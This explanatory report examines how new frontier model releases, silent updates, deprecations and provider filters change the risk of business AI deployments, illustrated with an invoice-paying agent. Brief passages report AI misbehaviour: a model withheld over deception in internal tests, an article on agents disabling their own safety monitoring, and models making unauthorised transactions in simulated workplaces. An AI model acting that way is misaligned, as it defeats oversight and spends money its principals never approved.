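# Do frontier AI capability jumps change the risk of business applications built on the models?

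## What is a capability jump, and how could it change a deployment's risk?

Most companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) run it on models that other firms trained. A provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains a model and offers it to others through an online service or as downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A deployer builds or runs an application on a provider's model, as a bank might with a customer-service assistant or a law firm with a tool for searching contracts. The deployment is the whole application in use, including the model, the prompts that instruct it, its tools, data access and permissions, and the checks and people around it. Providers release new models every few months, and each release raises the question of whether the applications built on the old model have become safer, riskier or neither.

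Many deployments are now agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. A plain chatbot only returns text and leaves any action to a person. Suppose a manufacturer's finance department uses an agent to process the roughly 100,000 invoices that suppliers email each year. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, compares the two, and either schedules the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk. It can make ordinary mistakes, such as paying the same bill twice or misreading a decimal point, and it can also pay a fraudster.

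A capability jump occurs when a new model release mostly succeeds at tasks the previous release mostly failed. Whether a release is a jump depends on the task, so the same release can be a jump for debugging software but not for reading invoices.

### How large are recent jumps?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore be expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take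 a skilled professional two hours. The agent usually finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a deployer that reviews its risks annually could be comparing models whose horizons differ by that much.

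A single release can also be a large step. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, described one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. On those estimates, Opus 4.5 would probably fail a task that takes an engineer eight hours and Opus 4.6 would probably complete it, which is a capability jump in the sense used here. Cotra did not take the twelve hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by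 a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

How much of this carries over to office work is disputed, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs are messier. *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique by Witkin, draws on METR's own list of differences, in which METR admits that very few of the tasks are "punishing", a limitation that matters a good deal for a payments agent. Newer measurements from real workplaces show smaller numbers but the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is a big gain, but the agents still failed slightly more often than they succeeded. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that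 serve models to users.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, though two of them lead Epoch AI's general capability index. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on judgment-heavy tasks, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to "borderline above" it within a year.

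Task length is hardly an obstacle for the invoice agent, because a clerk needs only minutes to match an invoice. The finance department cares about reliability over a great many short cases. An agent that handled 99% of them correctly would still mishandle 1,000 invoices a year. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could skew the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. The horizons themselves could be much shorter, though. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Those are research tasks, so the figures do not transfer to invoices, but they suggest that a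 27-hour horizon does not mean every shorter task is safe to hand over.

### Baseline risk and the loss formula

Risk managers separate inherent risk, the risk of an activity before any controls, from residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are working. A deployment's baseline risk is the residual risk recorded at its last assessment, and later changes are judged against it. The actual residual risk can change soon after the assessment, and nobody will know until someone measures it again.

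A simple formula gives the level a number:

**expected yearly loss = exposures × chance each goes wrong × share not caught × loss per case, summed over scenarios**

A scenario is one way of losing money or doing harm. For the invoice agent, paying a genuine bill twice and paying a forged bill are different scenarios, and each needs its own line because the inputs differ. Every genuine invoice the firm receives is an exposure to double payment, while only the forged ones it receives are exposures to fraud. The chance that each exposure goes wrong is the agent's error rate on that kind of case. The share not caught is the fraction of errors that get past the firm's checks, and the loss per case is what an uncaught error costs after any recovery.

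Suppose the agent gets 1% of genuine invoices wrong and the checks stop nine errors in ten. Without checks, 1,000 bad payments would go out each year; with them, 100 would. The checks are therefore worth 900 times the loss per case each year. Other controls act on other factors. For example, a cap on automatic payments lowers the loss per case but doesn't stop any errors.

Because the factors multiply, a change in one can offset an improvement in another. If a better model halves the error rate and the firm responds by giving it three times as many invoices, expected loss rises by half, other things being equal. Loss per invoice still falls, and a firm that would have had to pay those invoices anyway should compare the agent with the clerks it replaced.

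The formula gives an average loss, which doesn't show whether losses happen together. A hundred unrelated errors spread over a year can have the same expected cost as one misunderstanding repeated on a hundred invoices in an afternoon, but the two affect the company's cash flow and its suppliers very differently.

### How a jump moves each factor

People who expect a better model to be safer are thinking of one factor, the chance that a case goes wrong. They will often be right. A model that reads smudged scans and odd layouts more accurately, for example, makes fewer mistakes on them. But a model can gain general ability and still become less suited to a given job. Zvi, in *AI #197*, a weekly commentary on AI, judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. That is one user's impression, but it shows why a deployer cannot use a leaderboard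 to determine how often a model will go wrong in its own application.

Exposures tend to rise, because people delegate more to tools that work. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Spending is only a loose proxy for the number of tasks, and AI researchers are not typical customers. Exposures can also fall, for instance if a better agent finishes in one attempt a job that used to take several, each of which could have sent something to the wrong place.

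The share of errors that goes uncaught is harder to predict. A stronger model can check each scheduled payment against the order before the money moves, and it may flag its own doubtful cases more accurately. But its remaining errors may look more like correct work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that people must substantially correct. Reviewers may also check less carefully after a long run of good results.

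Loss per case depends mostly on how much an agent's permissions allow it to change or disclose. The deployer sets those permissions, and may expand them after a new model release if it decides that an agent good enough to schedule payments is also good enough to amend supplier records. A more capable agent could also do more good or harm with the permissions it already has, and it could limit losses by noticing a problem and stopping early. The size of a capability jump does not determine which of these effects is larger.

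### Three routes by which a jump arrives

A capability jump most obviously affects risk when the deployed model changes. The finance department switches to a new release, or the provider alters the hosted model without changing its name, and the agent reads the next invoice differently. Any term in the formula could then change, though the change shows up first in the error rate.

A capability jump can also change the risk of a deployment that hasn't itself changed, because the deployer can't control which models other people use. Fraudsters, suppliers and customers all have access to new releases, and a forged invoice written with a better model is likely to be harder to spot. According to *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, from the AI-at-work newsletter One Useful Thing, 180 models now outperform the version of GPT-4 released in 2023. Many are free to download, and nineteen can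 run on a phone. Advances elsewhere can also weaken the technology around a deployment. Zvi reported in December 2026 that the US government and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Such advances can mean that a payments system needs an upgrade even if nobody has changed it.

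Finally, the provider may change its safeguards or its terms. If a model can do more harm, its provider has reason to add filters, restrict certain uses or monitor accounts more closely, though competition may push it to loosen these controls. Suppose the manufacturer buys laboratory chemicals, and a new filter meant to stop weapons research starts blocking the invoices for them. Bills then go unpaid, even though the agent is as capable as before. The new terms may also prohibit a use that the old ones allowed, and a firm that doesn't reread them will go on assuming that it complies.

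### Does risk belong to the model or to the use?

The underlying disagreement is about whether risk comes from the model or from how it is used. A deployer could apply the provider's test results, or its own from an earlier project, to each new application if the risk comes from the model. But if it comes from the use, a deployer can learn little from those results until someone describes the application.

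In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) make a practical case for reusing findings about a model's risks when the model is put to a new use. They split an AI system into parts, such as the use, its context, the training data, the model and the prompt, and attach risks to each. A tendency to hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, belongs to the model and stays with it. Fine-tuning or added guardrails may make the tendency matter less, but in their framework it remains on the list of risks. A company that puts the same model to a second use has to examine the new use and context, but can keep its findings about the model. Since testing is expensive and most firms buy their models from other companies, this could save them a lot of money.

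Piorkowski and colleagues also argue that which risks matter depends on how a model is used. The same low rate of false summaries may be harmless for a film review but serious for a legal contract. Their demonstration is small, covering only five risks. A panel of five researchers wrote fourteen warning conditions for these risks, and the team turned them into questionnaires for people to fill in when they define a use, acquire a model and build the application. They illustrate the method with a chatbot for a visitor centre but do not test whether the questionnaires identify the right risks.

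In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The text can be indistinguishable from an ordinary work message about a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model drafting the text has no access to, so the only way to guarantee that a model refuses phishing emails is to have it refuse to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

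The two authors say their argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. They think it applies "less strongly" to accidents and to attacks that feed a model hostile input, which are the main worries for the invoice agent. They also name exceptions, such as sexual imagery of children, where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues in reply that some protections make most sense inside the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it takes skill to tell which is which.

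Three of the four factors in the loss formula depend mostly on the deployment. Exposures and loss per case depend on it almost entirely, since testing a model cannot show how many invoices a firm receives or how large its payments are. The share of errors not caught depends mostly on the firm's checks, though it also varies with how visible the model's errors are. Only the chance of going wrong depends largely on the model, and it also depends on the cases, because a model that rarely errs on typed English invoices may err often on handwritten Portuguese ones. For an ordinary business application, then, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on three of the four factors. But a new release directly changes the chance of going wrong, and a deployer who ignored the model would miss that change.

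Piorkowski and colleagues' scheme carries findings about a model over to new uses, so it should also let a firm carry findings about a use over to a new model. A firm that upgrades the model behind its invoice agent could keep its analysis of suppliers, payment sizes and approval rules, and test only the new model's behaviour. This is sound as long as the use stays the same, but a capability jump is often the reason a firm changes the use.

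## How does a new model reach a product that already runs?

A firm can only retest when it knows that the model has changed. It usually knows, because one of its own engineers made the change. But providers also replace the model an application uses without the firm changing anything, and they give anywhere from six months' warning to none.

Most deployers use a model through the provider's application programming interface (API), a service that lets one program call another, and never hold a copy of the model themselves. Each request names a model, and the provider's servers run whichever model that name currently refers to. For the invoice agent, the name might be in one line of a configuration file. Most of what follows does not apply to a firm that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers, because the provider cannot change or withdraw that copy.

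### Upgrades that the deployer chooses

When a deployer chooses to upgrade, an engineer replaces the old model name with the new one. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, which reads as instructions for a coding agent, recommends changing the name first and leaving prompts and settings alone where possible. The next step is to compare the two models on task success, retries, tool calls, output format and the number of tokens (word fragments) they read and write. The comparison can reveal negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The deployer can also use the comparison as a compatibility gate, which blocks the new version from release until it meets thresholds the deployer has set.

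Changing that one line can alter more than the model. In its guide to moving to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model a "step-change improvement" over Opus 4.8 and a "drop-in upgrade" for it, at the same price, but also lists things that may break. Opus 4.8 used a separate reasoning stage only if the developer asked for one, whereas Opus 5 reasons first unless the developer turns that off. The application's cap on output length covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so an invoice agent with a tight cap could run out of room before it finishes. With reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so a finance department's payment instruction could appear in a log and never reach the payment system.

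Opus 5 also writes longer answers, checks its own work without being told to, and delegates more readily to subagents, which are agents that it starts and directs. Anthropic advises developers to limit the number of subagents and to remove old instructions to double-check, which now cause excessive checking. A finance department may have told its agent to check every total against the purchase order and counted that instruction as a control in its last risk assessment. Before deleting the instruction, a cautious department would want evidence that the model's built-in checking catches the same errors.

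When a firm that has skipped releases upgrades, it gets all the changes made in between. Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 and did not apply an instruction about one item to others. Suppose the invoice prompt says to flag a missing tax number on domestic invoices, and the old model had been flagging it on foreign ones too. After the upgrade, the foreign ones could go unflagged. Opus 4.7 also stopped returning a summary of its reasoning unless the developer requested one, which Anthropic describes as a silent change. A department that stored those summaries to review payment decisions would find them blank. Anthropic's *Migration guides* now also covers Claude Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models, so a firm that waits has more changes to handle.

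### Names that point to the latest release

Some deployers use a model name that always refers to the provider's newest release. Google offers one such name, `gemini-flash-latest`, and promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind the name. According to its release notes, Google switched the name to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An application using the name therefore changed models twice in four months, and the first of those models was not yet a stable release.

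The alternative is a pinned version, a fixed release that the application names explicitly. It can be hard to tell from a name whether it is pinned. `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias that pointed to the most recent dated release of Sonnet 4.5, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* notes that developers commonly mistake the newer style of name for an alias. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new release a week after it came out, and recommended full dated names for production.

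Google's terms for fixed names are looser. Google recommends that most production applications use a specific stable model, but promises only that stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, it deprecated `gemini-3.5-flash`, which it had used as its example of a stable name, and began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same day, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been in general release for eight weeks, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though customers may have received one by email. If a firm had followed Google's advice and pinned Gemini 3.7 Flash, its application would have kept working, but on a model the firm had never tested.

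Even then, which model a firm gets may depend on where it buys access. Google Cloud sells Gemini through a separate service with its own terms, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported in mid-November. If the rerouting applied only to the developer API, two companies could request the same model name on the same day and get different models.

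### Changes behind an unchanged name

A silent update changes a hosted model's behaviour without changing the name the application calls. The best-known early evidence is from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first version of the study, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from about 98% to 2%, and the share of its programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

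Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had shown much skill. In the programming test, the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped even correct code from running directly.

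Their criticism refutes the claim that the model had become less capable. But an application that passed the answers straight to a computer would still have failed, whatever the reason. The two versions had separate dated names, so a firm that pinned the March version would have avoided the change until OpenAI retired that version, while a firm that called plain "gpt-4" would have been switched to the new one.

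Pinning a model does not stop the systems around it from changing. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it does update other parts of the service, including the router that directs requests to servers, the safety filters, and the sampling software that picks each piece of text from the model's predictions. Anthropic says these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely cause if a pinned model starts to act differently.

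The differences have sometimes been larger than that. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 while the model names stayed the same:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing.
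- A misconfigured server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A bug in the software that prepares code for the chips sometimes discarded the most likely next piece of text.

Anthropic's own tests missed much of the damage, partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake. The routing was also "sticky", so once a customer's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. Some firms were therefore affected more than the overall rates suggest. If the invoice agent had been affected this way, its errors would have come in a cluster, and the finance department could not have found the cause in its own records.

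Employees who use a chat product directly have even less control. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the head of ChatGPT as saying that OpenAI had begun testing a system that switches individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. A clerk who drafts replies to upset suppliers in ChatGPT could get answers from two models in one conversation without noticing, although ChatGPT names the active model if asked. OpenAI acknowledges in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect workflows.

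### Filters that refuse requests or pass them to another model

A provider can also put a filter in front of the model. Anthropic introduced real-time cybersecurity safeguards with Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 has classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests for dangerous content. A firm moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would encounter these filters for the first time. When a filter blocks a request, the application receives a refusal and its category instead of an answer.

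When the model refuses a request, the application has to handle the refusal itself by default. A badly written invoice agent might treat any reply as a finished job and mark the invoice as processed. The developer can instead opt in to a fallback, still in beta, that automatically runs the refused request on another model. For cybersecurity refusals, that model is Opus 4.8. The fallback lets the work continue, but the deployment then runs on two models that behave differently, and the firm's risk assessment should cover both.

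Few invoices should trigger a cybersecurity filter. An itemised bill for hiring hackers to test a company's systems might, and a security firm that uses Claude to look for software flaws would run into the filters far more often. Anthropic lets such firms apply for reduced restrictions through its Cyber Verification Program. But checking once, at the time of the upgrade, is not enough, because Anthropic may change its safety classifiers under a pinned model name, and a request that passed one month could fail the next.

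### Forced moves when a version retires

Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's equivalent list and Google's *Gemini deprecations* set out rather different terms.

| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
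| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | The standard API stops accepting them | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | None stated for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | They fail, or go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: released on 13 August 2026, rerouted from 8 October |

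Letting a request fail is often safer than sending it to a different model. If the invoice agent stops, suppliers wait for their money, but the clerks soon find out. If it carries on with an untested model, the department may learn of the change only from the new model's mistakes. Switching models might still be reasonable for a customer helpline or a hospital booking system, where an outage would do more harm than a few odd answers.

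The stated minimums are also an imperfect guide. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to qualify for six, and OpenAI does not explain the shorter period in its list. Anthropic emails affected customers of its own API, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude follow their own schedules. A firm that buys Claude through either service has to look up the date itself.

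Google describes its listed shutdown dates as the earliest possible ones. It promises advance notice of the exact date but does not say how much. In June 2026, it listed 16 October for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In September, it said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them to existing users until further notice. Before the listed date, however, users on Google's developer forum reported that the model had stopped answering. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, one user wrote that an application was completely offline. The model came back, and one user suspected that somebody had disabled the wrong one. The thread contains no explanation from Google, but it shows that a model can also disappear by accident.

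A firm that pins a model version for stability may face one large change, on a date the provider chooses, instead of a series of small ones. Anthropic recommends replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5, which skips Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. By METR's estimates, the step from 4.5 to 4.6 alone was a capability jump. OpenAI likewise points users of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to GPT-6 Luna.

The finance department receives about 16,000 invoices in sixty days, enough to compare two models on routine bills. But it may receive no year-end credit notes or annual insurance premiums in that time, so it would need to keep old examples of those to test the models on.

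Fine-tuned models, which a firm has trained further on its own examples, are harder to replace. On OpenAI's platform, a fine-tuned model shuts down together with the model it came from. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning to its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down. A company whose invoice agent runs on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose that model and have no self-serve way to make a new one there. It could try to get similar results from a newer model with a good prompt, or ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity, which in some cases keeps a model available after its shutdown date.

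A provider can also shut down the tools its customers use to test a replacement model. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the shutdown of GPT-5. Customers who kept their test cases there had to move them to other software while choosing a new model.

### Losing a model without notice

Published notice periods do not cover government orders. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic temporarily disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, after the Trump administration ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The administration was reportedly concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, so a deployer in the United States with no foreign staff or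 customers could also have lost access. Anthropic now lists both models as active.

Pinning does not help in such a case, because the pinned version is no longer available. The security executives IT Brew interviewed recommended building systems that let a firm swap one model for another, and one suggested a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models. This is sensible, but a firm that switches to a spare model it has never tested on its own work is making an unplanned upgrade or downgrade in an emergency. The finance department would need to run its sample invoices through the spare as well, and repeat the test whenever either model changed. Many companies would spend less by having clerks process invoices by hand for a week.

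Sometimes an expected model does not arrive. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, reportedly because the model had shown more deception in internal tests than earlier models (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). The cancellation did not interrupt any running application, but it affected firms that had planned around the release. For example, a finance department that had put off fixing a known weakness in its agent, expecting the next model to fix it, would have had to live with the weakness for longer or fix it after all.

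## Can a better model do worse at a particular job?

It is reasonable for a finance department to wait for a better model to fix its agent's weaknesses. Newer models usually make fewer ordinary errors than the ones they replace, which is the main reason to expect a capability jump to lower a deployment's risk. But a new model can make fewer errors on average and still fail in some cases the old one handled, and those failures may be the expensive ones.

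### Evidence that newer models make fewer errors

*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026 on the same ten fictional cases of stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played the patient, in Japanese, and graded every conversation. Each model could ask up to 20 questions, then had to propose tests and treatment one step at a time. The October models produced 27 hallucinations and 14 critical mistakes, errors that could directly threaten the patient's life. The June models produced six hallucinations and three critical mistakes, and the average score rose from 48.7% to 69.5%.

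The neurosurgeon knew which model was which, and the two groups came from different sets of companies. The two best performers in June were Anthropic models, and the October group had none. That probably doesn't explain all of such a large fall. But two models in each group gave a clot-dissolving drug at the Western dose instead of the Japanese one, so that mistake did not become rarer. A company whose house rules differ from common practice could likewise see general errors fall while violations of its own rules continue.

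OpenAI compares successive models on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, reports slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer for Astra than for Sol. Because earlier models failed in these conversations, the test is good at showing which errors a new model fixes, but poor at detecting new errors on questions that earlier models answered correctly.

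Astra also did better than Sol in simulated workplaces that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. The better model therefore made much less difference with this basic control in place, and baseline risk should be judged on the rates with the control.

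Some errors have hardly declined. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models recommended software packages that do not exist. The rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which they define as giving the same result on repeated runs, coping with reworded instructions and recognising likely failures. In their customer-service test, the newest models broke fewer rules overall, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

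### How a higher average hides new failures

The negative flip rate is the chance that the new model gets a case wrong, given that the old one got it right:

**negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases the old model got right**

Suppose the finance department tests both models on 1,000 old invoices. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 940, with a negative flip rate of 3%. Since 3% of 900 is 27, the results look like this:

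| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| **Old model wrong** | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The new model correctly processes 67 invoices that the old model got wrong and makes errors on 27 that the old model got right, for a net gain of 40. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but those two averages don't show that 27 of the new model's 60 errors are on invoices the department used to process correctly.

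The department has to compare the two models invoice by invoice, because it can't work out the flip rate from the averages. With 900 and 940 right, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 60, depending on whether the models fail on the same invoices. The averages do set an upper limit, because a new model cannot have more negative flips than errors. If it handles 99.4% of 100,000 invoices correctly, it can have at most 600 negative flips.

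Researchers calculate this measure in several ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image recognition by Yan and colleagues, divides the flips by all cases, which would give 2.7% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides them by the new model's errors, which would give 45%. All three figures describe the same 27 invoices, so a reader comparing published rates has to check each denominator.

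### How common are negative flips?

*MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, was an early study of the problem in large language models. It found negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks. The researchers trained an adapter, a small add-on that made the new model agree more often with the old one. The adapter reduced negative flips and kept most of the improvement, but a firm can use this method only on a model it can train.

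Sheng and Lu (2026) give more detailed figures in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied six updates to open-weight models on six benchmarks. Five of the updates were within a family, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 or Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They treated the sixth, Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because it was such a large step. The table gives the range across the other five.

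| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | Simpler maths problems | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH | Harder maths problems | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
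| MBPP | Short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every comparison had negative flips, which are questions the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. In the most extreme case, an updated Mistral model scored 1.8 points higher on MATH but failed 55% of the questions the old version had answered correctly.

The highest flip rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a working business application. On GPQA, the models scored not far above the 25% they would get by guessing, so many of the flips were probably lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on GSM8K, which had a flip rate of 2.6%, is closer to a working application because the old model already got more than 90% of the problems right.

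Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would identify likely flips, so that a firm could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures of how far the update had shifted the model's behaviour helped more often on harder maths and code. Confidence was much less useful in realistic conditions, where a firm doesn't know which questions the old model would get right. On MMLU-Pro, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82–85% of the time among questions the old model had got right, but only 59–63% of the time across all questions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three comparisons where they tried this.

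The models in the study were all small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. None used an explicit reasoning stage, and the newest dates from April 2025. The study is good evidence that an update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail cases that the previous version got right, but the failure rates it found may not apply to the hosted models that most firms use.

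Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions of several models, including the commercial models Gemini and GPT, to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. They kept the prompts the same throughout and compared the grades with human ones. Whether upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini improved the results depended on the prompt. On one of the two datasets, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% under a simple prompt, but rose from 39% to 45% under a prompt that worked through a list of questions.

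Under the simple prompt, 28% of the grades flipped from right to wrong in that upgrade. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures are possible only if it is a share of all grades. That makes the negative flip rate, as defined here, nearly 50%. The same conversion gives about 5% for the change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which Google made for its API customers in October. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the new grades may be defensible.

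In a single comparison, ordinary variation can also look like a flip. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents capable of solving a task often fail when they try it again, so some cases would appear to flip even if the model stayed the same.

It isn't clear whether a bigger jump means more flips. *MUSCLE* found more flips when the gain in performance was small. Yu and colleagues found few between the closely related Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and many between GPT generations. The two findings are compatible if the number of flips depends on how differently the new model behaves, since two models can have similar scores and still fail on different cases.

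### Why a case that worked can stop working

Developers usually adjust a prompt until the current model stops making mistakes, so the prompt contains corrections for that model's weaknesses. Suppose the old invoice agent often overlooked changed supplier details, so the department added an instruction in capital letters never to pay an invoice that differed from the supplier record. A new model that follows instructions more literally might then hold every invoice that shortens "Street" to "St". Yu and colleagues found this sort of strictness in the Gemini Flash models. It accounted for 14% of the failures they analysed under the simple prompt, and an overly strict threshold accounted for 33% under the longer one. These shares are approximate, because another model classified the failures and the researchers checked only 50 by hand.

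A firm can repair some of these flips by rewriting its prompts. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account of one company moving a commercial product to a new model, notes that a prompt written for the old model makes it hard to judge the new one fairly. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration, and a structured method later cut that to a couple of weeks.

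New models may also refuse different requests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on obscure facts. When GPT-4.1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one at least 98% of the time instead of declining. The small GPT-5 models did so only 3–4% of the time. Most firms would welcome that change, but their applications then have to handle more refusals. The next release can also refuse less often. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors did.

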